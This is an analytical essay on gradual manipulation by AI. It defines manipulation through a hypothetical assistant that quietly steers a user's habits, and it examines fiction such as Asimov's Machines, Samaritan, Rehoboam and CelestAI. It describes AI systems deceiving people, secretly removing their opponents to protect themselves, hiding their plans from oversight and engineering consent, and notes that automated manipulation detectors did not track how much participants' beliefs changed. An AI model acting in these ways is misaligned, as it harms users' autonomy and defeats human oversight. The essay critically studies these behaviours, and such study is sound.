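# Gradual manipulation of humans by a superintelligent AI in fiction and thought experiments

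## What counts as gradual manipulation

Gradual manipulation by a superintelligent AI is a recurring idea in science fiction, philosophy and AI safety research. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, including understanding and influencing people. In these stories and arguments, the system uses small suggestions, mild pressure and advice fitted to each person to get its way without force. It spreads these over months or years, so that no single step looks decisive. Writers have used the idea to ask how people could lose control of their lives, or of a whole society, while agreeing to each step.

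What counts as gradual manipulation depends largely on what "manipulation" means, and philosophers disagree about that. An ordinary case without a superintelligence illustrates most of the distinctions.

### One assistant, several kinds of influence

Suppose Ana talks to an AI assistant every day for five years. It keeps her calendar, drafts her messages and answers her questions about money, health and friends. The company that runs the assistant earns more when she spends her evenings at home talking to it. At the start, she sings in a choir on Thursdays. By the end, she has left the choir, sees few of the people she knew there, and asks the assistant about nearly everything. Whether anything went wrong depends on how the assistant brought about these changes.

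Suppose the AI showed Ana records showing that she slept badly after most rehearsals and was exhausted on most Fridays. Suppose it also told her that the company gains when she stays in, and left the decision to her. This would be rational persuasion, which means influencing someone with honest reasons that they can examine and endorse. Ana could check the records, discount the advice because of the company's interest, and keep singing.

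Or suppose the AI gave no reasons and instead changed the layout of her week, so that Thursday evening showed as free unless she tapped to add the rehearsal. That would be a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that makes one option more likely without forbidding the others or making them noticeably harder to choose. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate and does not mention the 10% death rate. The two figures are equivalent, but some evidence suggests that more patients agree to the operation when they are told the survival rate.

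The effect of nudges on behavior can be measured, but people disagree about whether nudges are manipulative. Defenders point out that every calendar has to show something by default, so a designer who picks the default on purpose adds no influence that was not already there. In reply, the encyclopedia gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the doors has still wronged him. So it matters who chose the default on Ana's calendar, and why.

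Pressure means making it harder or more uncomfortable to refuse, but still possible. The assistant asks Ana every Thursday whether she is sure, lists the work she has not finished, and is curt with her for a day after each rehearsal. Ana sees what it is doing and gives in because going to rehearsal has become unpleasant. If it had locked her out of her bank account until she resigned, that would have been coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative.

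Deception gives her a false belief. The assistant tells her that the conductor has cancelled the rehearsal, or that he complained about her voice.

In the last version, the assistant tells no lies and never nags. It mentions the choir only on evenings when it can tell she is tired. It raises her worries about work on Thursday afternoons but not on Mondays. It is warmest on the nights she stays in. Ana concludes that she has lost interest in singing. This is manipulation, which means influencing someone towards a goal by bypassing their judgement, without their full awareness or understanding. Deception is one way to do this, but well-timed true statements can do it too.

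Ordinary usage is looser. The encyclopedia lists ten tactics someone might try on a friend after honest reasons have failed, from charm and exaggeration to nagging, guilt and threats to sulk, and holds that each could reasonably be called manipulation. The philosopher Robert Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) groups nagging and emotional blackmail with gaslighting and misdirection. On that usage, the curt, nagging assistant also manipulates Ana. It is still useful to keep "pressure" as a separate word, because someone under pressure knows that something is pushing her and can object, while someone whom the assistant steers by its timing is unaware of anything to resist.

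### Hidden influence, or influence that makes people go wrong

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence a person's decisions by targeting and exploiting weak points in how that person decides. On this view, the influence is manipulation because it is hidden, meaning that the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

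Influence can be hidden in this sense even if Ana knows that something is influencing her. A smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet may know nothing about the psychology of disgust, but she can guess who put the picture there and why, and she can allow for it. If alcohol firms had secretly paid for the picture, hoping that smokers would turn to drink, her guess would be wrong and the influence would be hidden. Ana likewise knows that the assistant advises her but is mistaken about what the advice is for.

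Susser and his co-authors argue that manipulation harms a person's autonomy, her capacity to govern her life by her own reasons, and that this harm is deeper than any loss of money. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so a loss of autonomy has to be shown by testing and does not follow from the definition of manipulation. If that is right, proof that the assistant secretly steered Ana would not settle how much damage it had done to her.

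In a 1996 paper, Noggle proposed that manipulation is the attempt to make a target's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain norms. A belief falls short if it is false, a pattern of attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes this view, which treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, as the most influential account, but argues that it fails.

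Its supporters disagree about whose standard determines what is false or unfitting. Noggle's 1996 version uses the manipulator's own view, while others, such as Jason Hanna, use an objective standard. An assistant that judged Ana's weariness with the choir to be reasonable, if software can make such judgments, would not count as manipulating her on Noggle's version but might on Hanna's.

The two accounts give opposite results in the following case. Ana has mentioned that she drinks more than she would like. Without telling her, the assistant adds accurate articles about alcohol and sleep to her morning reading, a few a week for a year. She comes to worry about her drinking exactly as much as the facts warrant, and she cuts down. On the hidden-influence account, the assistant has manipulated her, because she mistakes a change it planned for her own. On Noggle's account, it has not, because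 her beliefs are true, her worry is warranted, and she wants something she has reason to want.

An open guilt trip reverses the verdicts. Suppose the assistant says it will be lonely on Thursday, and Ana sees through the remark but feels guilty and stays in anyway. Noggle counts this as manipulation because her guilt is unfitting. Susser and his co-authors do not, because a person who can see an influence and weigh it is still making her own decision, perhaps for a bad reason. The case of the alcohol articles matters more for stories about superior machines, because on Noggle's account a machine that steered people secretly and well would not be manipulating them as long as it introduced no errors.

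Noggle's later "Mistake Account", covered in the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tries to explain pressure in the same way. He argues that pressure works when the target gives in against her better judgement, which is a mistake just as a false belief is. The encyclopedia leaves open whether this argument is convincing.

For practical purposes, researchers on AI risk have settled for a simpler definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, in which honest and rational arguments lead people to authentically endorse their new beliefs. The report also acknowledges that researchers disagree about where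 to draw the line.

Bengio and colleagues' wording is closer to the hidden-influence account than to Noggle's, since it applies whether or not the target ends up worse off or mistaken. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) combines the two accounts by defining manipulation as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities in beliefs, desires or emotions and steers people away from rational thinking. The alcohol articles count as manipulation under Bengio and colleagues' wording, but probably not under Shen and colleagues'.

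It is also unclear whether manipulation requires intent. Perhaps nobody told the assistant to end Ana's singing. The company trained it to keep people talking, and training reinforced whatever had that effect. Susser and his co-authors think that manipulation requires an intention to hide the influence, so by their definition this assistant would not be manipulating Ana. The encyclopedia lists several alternatives, including that no intent is necessary, that such systems manipulate only in a looser sense, or that the designers are at fault for taking too little care. The philosopher Michael Klenk proposes that manipulation is influence exercised without regard to whether the method reveals reasons to the target. This definition is easier to apply to software, because investigators can examine what a company rewarded a system for without first deciding whether the system has intentions.

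### What "gradual" adds

Gradual manipulation happens in many small steps over weeks, months or years, so that no single step looks decisive. Suppose Ana, who sings in a choir, starts using an AI assistant. In the first spring, it suggests that she skip one rehearsal after a bad week, and she sensibly agrees. In the second year, she goes to rehearsal every other week. In the third, she stops singing in concerts because she has missed too many rehearsals, and then she resigns. After that, her friends from the choir write less often, and the assistant drafts short replies to them.

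People often do each of these things for good reasons, and a friend who read one week of the conversations would find nothing wrong. A definition that requires a manipulative act can therefore miss the case, because the hidden part is the direction of the whole series. The hidden-influence account covers the case fairly well, since the plan can be hidden even when every step is open. Noggle's account is harder to apply if each remark was true and each worry was appropriate that day. The case then counts as manipulation only because Ana falsely believes that her interest faded by itself.

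Ana agreed to every step, and consent normally counts for a lot. But by the time she agreed to resign, she had already missed many rehearsals, was less close to the other singers, and trusted the assistant's view of her tiredness more than her own. The earlier steps had helped shape how she judged the later ones. Some familiar tactics work this way on a small scale. According to the encyclopedia, gaslighting makes people doubt their own judgement, which may leave them more open to further manipulation. A person can approve each step even though they would have refused the whole sequence at the start. The assistant never asked Ana to give up the choir and her friends there in exchange for its company. If it had asked on the first day, she would have said no.

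Step-by-step change in a person's preferences does not prove manipulation, since a good education can have the same effect. A student who spends five years with a gifted teacher may approve of every lesson and end up with tastes she would once have rejected. Philosophers have proposed tests of whether a changed preference is still a person's own.

Forgetting makes any such test harder to apply. People tend to compare this month with last month, and Ana gradually forgets what Thursdays used to be like. If the assistant also keeps her diary, it controls the best record of what she was like before it influenced her. Shen and colleagues list the reversibility of an action among the factors that affect how serious a manipulation is, along with the person's vulnerability and any imbalance of power. Ana can make up for one missed rehearsal the following week, but she can't easily make up for five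 years of them, and there was no date on which the loss became permanent.

Philosophers of free will use "manipulation" for the much more drastic reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states at once, by brain engineering or brainwashing. The encyclopedia calls this global manipulation, distinguishes it from the everyday kind, and notes that few people have explored how the two are related. Gradual manipulation would connect the two, since it uses everyday means but could have nearly the same result as global manipulation. The most doubtful part of the idea is that everyday tactics would have to keep adding up in one direction for years.

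### From an assistant to a superintelligence

Ana's assistant needs patience and a good memory more than genius. A superintelligence would be more skilled at predicting which suggestion she would accept, finding a plausible reason for it, and foreseeing which of her friends would notice, and it could do the same for millions of other people. It would also make the definitions harder to apply. Rational persuasion assumes that listeners can examine the reasons they hear, which is doubtful when the speaker is far more intelligent than they are. Influence is hidden if a person could not easily become aware of it, and given that gap in ability, almost anything a superintelligence did might qualify.

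Nobody has observed such a system, so the evidence about it varies widely in kind. In a story, the author decides what works, so the story can show that a course of events is imaginable and what it might feel like from inside, but not how likely it is. A thought experiment, like the one about the alcohol articles, stipulates the facts in order to test a concept or a moral judgement. A scenario is a dated, step-by-step account that researchers offer as a possible future, and readers can dispute each step and later compare it with events. An experiment compares people who were exposed to an influence with people who were not, and can show cause and effect for the people, system and period it covered. Observation of systems in use covers people's real lives over longer periods but seldom isolates the cause, since the people who rely most on an assistant may have differed from the rest to begin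 with.

The experiment by Shen and colleagues partly resembles Ana's situation. In it, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. In some conditions the model had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers also analyzed the conversations with four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, but the results did not track how much participants' beliefs had changed. Manipulative-looking wording is evidently a poor guide to influence, at least within one conversation.

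Ana has had about 1,800 conversations, and a study of single sessions cannot measure their combined effect. Each conversation might also have less effect in ordinary life than in a study. Bengio and colleagues point out that people outside the laboratory face greater consequences for being wrong and may hear competing views, though Ana hears fewer of those views by her fifth year.

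## Stories in which machines steer a whole society

A writer can cover years of gradual manipulation in a few pages, whether the target is one person or a whole planet. The American author Isaac Asimov did so for a planet in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in his collection *I, Robot*. Its machines change who runs the factories and hardly try to persuade anyone.

### The errors in "The Evitable Conflict"

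In 2052, four giant computers called the Machines plan the world economy, one for each region of the Earth. War, famine and unemployment have ended. The Machines cannot enforce their instructions, but people follow them because the advice works. As robots, the Machines obey Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. Engineers used each artificial brain to design a more complicated one, and ten such steps produced the Machines, which no human can check any more.

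Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed some small mistakes. World Steel has made 20,000 long tons too much, at most a few days of world demand. The Mexican Canal is two months late. The mercury mines at Almaden in Spain are producing too little, and a food plant at Tientsin in China has laid off workers. The Machines are not supposed to make mistakes, and Byerley fears that the wars will return if they stop doing their job. He has the steel figures submitted to one of them, and it replies that the matter "admits of no explanation".

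He then tours the four regions and hears about people who have lost out. Rama Vrasayana ran an iodine plant that failed when a more efficient one opened in the same city. The Machine had allowed the new plant and not warned him to modernize or merge. Francisco Villafranca was the engineer in charge of the canal when a cave-in occurred, killing nobody. When officials ran his data through the Machine again, the answers did not match the ones he had used. He protested that the Machine had given him different answers the first time, refused a lower post, and quit. At Almaden, the company that controls the mines is selling out to a group of Spaniards.

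Byerley finds that Vrasayana and Villafranca belong to the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful people who oppose the Machines. So do five directors of World Steel and at least one of the men involved at Almaden. He suspects that the members are deliberately ignoring correct instructions, and accepting losses for now, so that the public will lose faith in the Machines and ambitious men can compete for power again. He plans to outlaw the Society, remove its members from every responsible post, and make future applicants swear that they do not belong to it.

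Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behavior, draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. She first argues that disobedience could not have caused the errors. Whenever an executive departs from his instructions, the Machine uses the departure as data for the next problem, so it learns how far and in which direction he strays and corrects for it. If the right output is 100 tons and a director always makes a tenth more than he is told to, the Machine tells him to make 91 and he makes about 100. If the Machines could correct for the disobedience and the losses happened anyway, then the Machines meant them to happen.

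She thinks the Machines are following the First Law. Because they work for all of humanity, the law becomes a duty not to harm humanity or let it come to harm. Economic disruption would do the most harm, and the destruction of the Machines is most likely to cause it, so they protect themselves first. They move their opponents out of positions of influence and hurt each of them as little as they can. Vrasayana, for example, now works as an engineer in the rival plant, with less pay and less responsibility.

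Calvin explains the Machine's silence in the same way. If people knew that the Machines were directing the future of civilization, and not just answering questions about steel, they might be unhappy and their pride might suffer. That would be a harm, so the Machine gives no explanation. Secrecy also keeps the Machine's methods effective, though Calvin does not mention this. A director who knew that the Machine was allowing for his habits could change them, and a member of the Society who knew that the Machine's advice was meant to ruin him would stop taking it.

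### How strong Calvin's case is

Calvin argues by elimination. She rules out a fault in the Machines because their director of research says it is impossible. She rules out false data because Hiram Mackenzie, who governs the Northern Region, says that a Machine rejects any figure that clashes with the rest of its data, such as an average July temperature of 57°F in Iowa. She rules out disobedience on her own judgment, which she admits is a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots. Anyone less certain that the Machines are perfect would return to the simpler explanation that they sometimes make mistakes. Ching Hso-lin, who governs the East, comes close to suggesting this. Yeast production there has grown twentyfold in a decade, with more than 2,000 strains and changing fashions in taste, and waste has risen from about 0.001% to just under 0.1%.

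The link to the Society is also weaker than it first looks. Nobody connects the layoffs at Tientsin, one of Byerley's original four examples, with a member, and Byerley replaces them with Vrasayana's bankruptcy. The Society recruits factory heads and company directors, so a list of firms in trouble would include some members' firms by chance. Asimov does not tell us how many members' firms did well, which an investigator looking for such a pattern around a real system would need to know.

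Villafranca's complaint is better evidence. If he was right, the Machine gave him one answer and his superiors another, and a record of the first answer would prove it. Nobody looks for that record, and Lincoln Ngoma, who tells Byerley about the case, cannot find the file on his desk.

If Calvin is right, the Machines do several different things that are easy to confuse. They deceive Villafranca, and they don't give Vrasayana a warning he had reason to expect. They take the mines from one company and let another have them, which changes nobody's mind. They manipulate the public mainly by letting everyone believe that they only answer the questions they receive. An experiment that measured changes in people's opinions would miss most of this, because the Machines' power comes from deciding who prospers.

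### The argument for benevolent hidden control

Byerley says it is horrible that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it may be wonderful, since all conflicts can now be avoided.

Calvin argues that humanity never had a say in its future, because the climate, the fortunes of war and economic forces that nobody understood always decided what happened. Byerley half conceded this earlier in the evening, when he told her that the dynastic, religious and colonial wars of the past had each seemed inevitable, had settled nothing, and had faded when social conditions changed. The Machines, she argues, do understand the economic forces, and they cannot wish people harm. Nobody else knows what would be best for humanity in the end. Calvin suggests that it might be a farming society, complete urbanization, a rigid caste system or anarchy, and that the Machines will take people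 there, preferably without telling them. On this view, the Machines have brought peace without taking away any control that people actually had.

Although the Machines' policy horrifies Byerley, it hurts dissenters less than his own plan would. He wants to bar every member of the Society from responsible work, and he admits that this would mean giving up some civil liberties. The Machines take influence away from a few people, who can still earn a living, and let everyone else go on joining the Society. But Byerley expects to take his plan through the Congress, where members of the Society could argue against it, and a later government could repeal it. Because the Machines' policy is secret, people can't argue against it or repeal it.

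I doubt that matters of control are as easily swapped as Calvin thinks.

Being at the mercy of the weather is different from being subject to someone's plan, because a drought would affect Vrasayana regardless of which society he belonged to. Unavoidable harms do not excuse a deliberate one, just as the unavoidable jostling in a crowded subway car does not excuse a deliberate push.

The Machines also count their own removal as a harm to humanity, so they have to treat every serious opponent as a danger, even one who is right. Byerley sees that if Calvin's theory is correct, the Society was right to fear that people were losing control, and its members are losing their posts for acting on that fear.

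The Machines' secrecy weakens Calvin's argument the most. A Machine with a mistaken idea of what is good for people would also protect itself and refuse to explain, so from outside it would look the same as one that was right. Asimov can stipulate that his Machines are benevolent, but the people who live under them cannot check, and nobody can stipulate it outside fiction. The story also gives reason to doubt Calvin's later claim that the Machines know the ultimate good of humanity. Mackenzie tells Byerley that they cannot replace experienced cotton buyers, who judge a tuft by its feel. The buyers cannot say what they are feeling for, so nobody knows what data to give the Machines.

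She may not be a neutral judge. Just before this story, she tells the narrator that she thinks Byerley himself was a robot, and asks what difference it would make.

Critics disagree about how hopeful the story is. A chronology from UC Santa Barbara lists it as an optimistic vision of world government by computer. Googe (2017), in a thesis that discusses the robot stories, presents Asimov as continuing to defend technology after the Second World War as a way to help humanity and even prevent conflict. Deseret News (2026) treats the ending as open and leaves the reader to choose between "horrible" and "wonderful". It compares the story to present-day AI that screens job applicants, manages supply chains and sets grocery prices, and argues that people give up a little control at each step in exchange for convenience. This argument fits Ching, who calls his own job largely a sinecure, but it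 does not depend on Calvin's theory, since people could give up control in this way without a manipulator.

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem praised the story's central theme on empirical grounds and for its value in thinking about the future. His praise is notable because his two-volume *Fantastyka i futurologia* painted a very unfavorable picture of American science fiction, as *Zwierciadło człowieczeństwa*, a Polish article on artificial intelligence in literature, notes. A reader can share Lem's interest in a society that depends on a planner it cannot check without believing that the planner could arrange a cave-in.

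### Samaritan: elections, markets and hired hands

The AIs in the American television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) are not bound by the First Law. The series starts as a crime drama set in present-day New York, in which a secret AI, also called the Machine, gives Harold Finch the social security numbers of people it expects to commit a crime or be the victim of one. Later seasons introduce a rival AI, Samaritan, which has fewer scruples about human free will. In io9's *Forget Skynet*, an interview with the creators Jonathan Nolan and Greg Plageman, Nolan describes the series as a game of asking what would follow if an AI takeover had already happened.

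Samaritan has far more information about individuals than Asimov's Machines seem to have. According to the fan-written Person of Interest Wiki, it scans a person's medical history, internet use, relationships, and reading and viewing habits. It can predict where someone is heading and detect when they depart from their routine.

Samaritan uses this knowledge more bluntly than one might expect. Gizmodo's *Person of Interest Delivers One of the Most Disturbing Episodes Ever* reviews an episode about a rigged election for governor of New York. Apple TV's *The Cold War* (2014) summarizes another, in which Samaritan controls the city for 48 hours and erases crime to lure the rival AI out of hiding. It then causes chaos and plants a virus in the stock exchange to start a crash, according to the Person of Interest Wiki. It also directs teams of loyal humans, some of whom kill for it.

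Its larger aim is government by machine. John Greer, a former British intelligence officer who serves Samaritan, believes that an AI should rule mankind, and the series traces this belief to his discovery in 1973 that his superior was a Soviet double agent. Like Calvin, he argues that people have governed badly and that a machine would do better, but unlike her, he can't point to a law that keeps the machine from hurting them.

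A pollster, Simon Lee, notices that something is off about the election when his candidate loses after being far ahead. He can tell because he has his own forecast to compare with the result, and his forecasts had never been wrong before. Byerley could similarly compare production plans with results. Most people have no such forecasts or plans for their own lives. Nolan gives another reason the public would miss the manipulation: people no longer believe a god controls the weather, and they have heard so many conspiracy theories that they might refuse to believe in a real conspiracy. That is plausible, although a public that believed every conspiracy theory would also have trouble identifying the true one.

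After Samaritan's operatives kill two of Finch's allies, he decides to do whatever it takes to destroy it. He and his remaining allies do this with a computer virus, ICE-9, as Person of Interest Wiki's *Destruction of Samaritan* describes, rather than by exposing Samaritan.

One episode suggests that such manipulation doesn't always need a superintelligence. A company develops an algorithm for controlling people's emotions without Samaritan's help, and Greer arrives at the end to buy the company. Gizmodo's reviewer took the point to be that people are easy to manipulate with or without Samaritan. If so, Samaritan adds coordination, because it can combine a method that others invented with its hold on elections and markets.

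### Rehoboam: predictions that make themselves true

The third season of *Westworld* (2020) comes closer to gradual manipulation, because its machine works through people's ordinary careers and family lives. After a nuclear disaster destroys Paris, Engerraund Serac and his brother set out to save humanity from itself. With money from the technology company Incite, they build a series of machines, which Bustle lists as Saul, David, Solomon and finally Rehoboam.

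In the third season of *Westworld*, Rehoboam uses a record of everything each person has done to compute the most likely path for each life. According to the entertainment site CBR, it then gives breaks to people it judges promising and holds the others back. One of those held back is Caleb, a former soldier whose file predicts that he will probably kill himself. CBR quotes the file's instructions: "Marriage Not Recommended, Children Not Allowed." Caleb is unaware of this. In a phone call quoted in Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3*, he says that people call the system a meritocracy, which picks the right people for the right jobs.

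The arrangement is hard for Caleb to detect, because each rejection looks like a fair verdict on him and he can't compare his life with the one he would have had. It also makes Rehoboam's forecasts hard to test by checking whether they come true. If the system keeps a man from good work and a family, and he then kills himself as predicted, Rehoboam looks accurate. But his death is little evidence that he was likely to die that way before the system intervened. To find out, someone would have to make predictions, keep them secret, and not act on them.

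The system fails to steer some people, whom the series calls outliers, and Serac deals with them by force. According to Kotaku Australia, he locks some away, including his own brother, and uses war as a "wood-chipper" for others. The A.V. Club's *Secrets are revealed in an unrevealing way on Westworld* describes a third method, "reprogramming", which Caleb has undergone. He hunted down other outliers without realizing that he was working for the system, and he does not remember that he shot his best friend. Reprogramming is global manipulation, not the everyday kind. The system can steadily steer everyone else only because Serac removes or reprograms the people it fails on.

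Rehoboam's forecasts fail in smaller ways too. Liam Dempsey Sr., who paid for the project, checks with Rehoboam that Serac will not hurt him. Serac then beats him to death, explaining that the machine misses brief moments, a "bubble of agency". Even a complete record of what people did doesn't let Rehoboam predict everything they will do, and Elite Daily suggests that this is why Serac wants data from Delos, a company whose theme park has produced a map of the human mind.

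Caleb learns why the system will not let him succeed only when Dolores, an android rebel, shows him. He later uses Solomon, the older machine, to gain control of Rehoboam and deletes it. Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Recap* explains, however, that Rehoboam's mission was only ever to delay the collapse of society, and that it may have been the only thing holding humanity together. The season leaves Calvin's question open in a harsher form, because Rehoboam offers only a delay, not the lasting peace of her Machines, and it takes away some people's freedom, memories or lives rather than a few careers.

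### Colossus: rule by open threat

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), by contrast, the computer takes power openly. The United States of North America gives Colossus irreversible control of its nuclear weapons, and Colossus links up with its Soviet counterpart. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus then announces that it rules the world, and destroys Los Angeles in response to sabotage.

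This is coercion, and people recognize and resist it. Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, organizes a resistance while under constant surveillance, using a fake love affair as cover for passing messages. He fails, but he knows what he is fighting, whereas Byerley, who has far more power and freedom, goes after the wrong people. Even so, Jones does not assume that people would resist open rule forever. Colossus tells Forbin that humanity will come to love it. Forbin vows "Never!", and the book's last word is "Never?"

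### What a plot can establish

A story can show that a mechanism of control is internally consistent. In all three stories of hidden control, the losers can blame something ordinary, such as a better competitor, a mistake in the calculations, a bad night at the polls, or a lack of talent. Readers can check this for contradictions, and Asimov's version is fairly consistent as long as the Machines are as good as his characters say. A story can also isolate a moral conflict more cleanly than real life does. Asimov's Machines mean well and do little harm, so a reader who still sides with Byerley has to object to something other than the harm.

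A story can't show that prediction and control on this scale are possible, because Asimov could simply write that they succeeded. To remove Villafranca without killing anyone, the Machine had to foresee the rain, how the cut would give way, where the workers would be standing, what his superiors would conclude, and perhaps that he would be too proud to take a lower post. A real system would have to get all of this right for many opponents at once, while its unintended errors harmed other people too. Ngoma recalls one such error, when a project in Mexico ran short of men because there were too few women nearby and nobody had thought to give the Machine any data about sex.

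## Stories in which a machine works on one person

A machine trying to get something from one person has less to foresee than one that arranges a cave-in and its aftermath. It has to know what that person wants and lacks, and it can adjust after each conversation. One of the fullest treatments is "Friendship is Optimal" (2012), a short novel based on the children's cartoon *My Little Pony*, by a fan who writes as Iceman. Its AI needs people's consent before moving them into its virtual world, so much of the plot concerns how it gets them to say yes.

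### The goal and the rule in "Friendship is Optimal"

The toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on the cartoon. Hanna, a leading AI researcher who runs the game studio Hofvarpnir, builds an AI to manage the game. The AI plays Princess Celestia, the ponies' ruler, and fans call it CelestAI. It has one fixed goal, to "satisfy values through friendship and ponies". According to the fan-written TV Tropes page *Friendship is Optimal*, Hanna had to switch off an earlier game AI that showed signs of wanting to take over the world, and she builds CelestAI partly to keep someone else's badly made AI from destroying humanity.

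CelestAI never questions its goal and looks for the best way to achieve it. A person who plays for an hour in the evening gets only an hour of satisfaction. If the person's mind ran inside the game, CelestAI could read it completely, measure its satisfaction, and tailor everything to it. So CelestAI invents uploading, which destroys the human body and continues the person's mind as a pony in a virtual Equestria. Each person lives in a "shard", a part of that world with surroundings and inhabitants designed for them.

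Hanna's rules forbid CelestAI to coerce anyone into uploading, or to upload or alter anyone without their spoken or written consent. But that consent counts even if the person doesn't understand what will happen, isn't sober, or has no other tolerable option. CelestAI's goal gives it a reason to upload everyone, so it treats consent as something to bring about.

### How Lars comes to agree

Lars works at Hofvarpnir and cares about money and status. He finds ponies girly, so the game itself has little hold on him.

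Lars first agrees to a business deal that CelestAI negotiates with Hasbro to let people "emigrate to Equestria". He is very critical of the terms, but he goes along because he stands to make a lot of money and can take the credit. His consent is fairly ordinary, since he knows what he is signing and why, although CelestAI can probably see much further ahead than he can.

Then other people leave. Many of the first are terminally ill. Later, people with necessary but unsatisfying jobs follow, and ordinary life starts to break down. Lars is rich, but there is less and less to buy, and he complains that the money is useless if he can't spend it on making himself happy. Everyone who left had agreed to go, but Lars had no say in their leaving, which took away much of what he would have stayed for.

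CelestAI next forces Lars to come and talk to it at an Equestria Experience center, where visitors can enter the virtual world. A furious restaurant owner there smashes a pony statue with a frying pan and threatens Lars with the pan. Lars loses his temper when CelestAI calls him Hoppy Times, his pony name. He objects that manipulating events until people upload is coercion. CelestAI replies that it isn't coercion by the definition in its programming.

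He also drinks a single virtual beer, which makes him drunk, and he agrees to upload. TV Tropes takes the scene to suggest that CelestAI injected a large amount of alcohol into his blood.

His first month as a pony is miserable. He then learns that CelestAI could have changed his brain to make him enjoy it, and that he would have refused had it offered at the start. He asks why it didn't arrange things so that he would come to want the change. CelestAI stares at him, and he realizes that it has done that. He asks for the change, gets it, and spends most of his time drinking and having sex.

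His consent had lost much of its value before he reached the center, because he was choosing between Equestria and a city that CelestAI's offer had emptied. That would have been true even if he had been sober, although he had helped to sell uploading and knew roughly what it was. The beer removed most of the value that remained. It is also the easiest reason to give for saying that his consent failed, since few legal systems would accept a drunk man's agreement to an irreversible procedure.

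Lars's final request is worth the least, even though he makes it sober and understands his reason for it. He asks because of the bad month, which CelestAI could have spared him. Afterwards he approves of the change, but CelestAI altered his brain so that he would. *The Elysium Proposal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a purer version of this problem, in which an AI may create only minds that enthusiastically consent to being created. A clever AI can obey this rule by designing a mind that would consent, so the rule protects the mind very little.

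### David gets a better offer

Another character, David, is lonely and has had no success with dating. CelestAI works on him mainly by giving him a romance in the game, with a pony called Butterscotch whom he defends from bullies. It also tells him that most attractive women at college chase a minority of "bad boys", and that people have lied to him about women wanting someone sweet. Iceman leaves open whether this is true, but it persuades David, and he uploads.

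CelestAI gives Butterscotch a full mind of her own only after this. It keeps most of her history but removes the constant bullying, which had given David his chance to be brave and which she no longer needed as a happy pony.

Unlike Lars, David still has a working society around him and could ask another student out, but CelestAI changes what he expects to happen if he does. He could test CelestAI's claim about dating by risking several rejections, but Butterscotch is there every evening and never rejects him. On the hidden-influence account, this is manipulation even if the claim is accurate, because David doesn't see how far his romance serves CelestAI's plan. On Noggle's account, whether this is manipulation depends more on whether CelestAI misled him about women or about Butterscotch. Companion apps that discourage users from leaving also use this kind of loneliness, but much less skillfully.

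### Consent when someone else arranges the alternatives

Having few alternatives does not by itself make consent worthless. A dying woman who uploads has death as her only alternative, but patients in the same position accept dangerous operations, and CelestAI didn't make her ill. A girl called Rachel runs away from an abusive mother and uploads at a center. Her alternative is also terrible, and CelestAI didn't cause it either. The objection in her case is that she is a child, and that the first adult who could help her might have offered a foster home.

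Lars is different because CelestAI helped make his alternatives worse. In "Coercion" (1969), Robert Nozick separated threats from offers by comparing each proposal with a baseline, which is what would happen in the normal or morally expected course of events. An offer makes a person better off than the baseline if they accept, and a threat makes them worse off than the baseline if they refuse. Uploading is an offer if the baseline is Lars's life when he walks into the center, which is bad and getting worse. But compared with his life before the game went on sale, it looks more like the second half of a plan that first took away what he had.

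A landlord could do the same by letting the heating fail and then offering his tenants a generous sum to move out. A tenant who accepts in January is better off than one who stays without heat, but her agreement is poor evidence that she wanted to leave, and nobody would accept it as a defense for letting the heating fail.

One can defend CelestAI here. It made other people an attractive offer, and they accepted. It damaged nothing that belonged to Lars, and none of those people owed it to him to stay and keep the restaurants running. When young people leave a village for a nearby city, the city hasn't coerced the residents who follow later because the bus has stopped running. If losing companions to a rival option made consent void, few decisions to move, marry or change jobs would count as free.

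This defense works for a city, which attracts people in general and has no plan for the last man in the village, but CelestAI was targeting Lars and would have tried something else if the empty streets had not moved him. According to TV Tropes, it could eventually arrange events so that almost anyone would agree, however reluctant they were at first. Consent is normally evidence that a choice suits a person, because they would probably have refused if it didn't. But if CelestAI gets a yes from 99 of every 100 people whom uploading suits, and also from 99 of every 100 whom it doesn't, then a yes is no evidence that uploading suits the person who gave it.

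TV Tropes adds that some readers needed to be told that the story is cosmic horror, not wish-fulfillment. Those readers have a point. The uploaded ponies are healthy and don't age, and most seem happy. Someone who judges a life by how satisfying it is could conclude that CelestAI did Lars a favor. But even if uploading was good for him, that wouldn't make his consent valid, just as operating on a patient who had refused would still be wrong if the operation succeeded.

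A 2016 post on a science-fiction blog, also titled *Friendship is Optimal*, remarks that the blog's own fictional superintelligence would also satisfy people with ponies, but under "rather tighter consent rules". Hanna could easily have tightened CelestAI's consent rule by requiring sobriety and an explanation, but protecting people's alternatives is harder. A rule against making anyone's alternatives worse would stop CelestAI from uploading a person whose friends would miss them. A rule against making them worse in order to win consent would require somebody to know CelestAI's purposes. *The Elysium Proposal* warns that even when people can find no way around a set of rules, a clever AI may find one that they can't understand.

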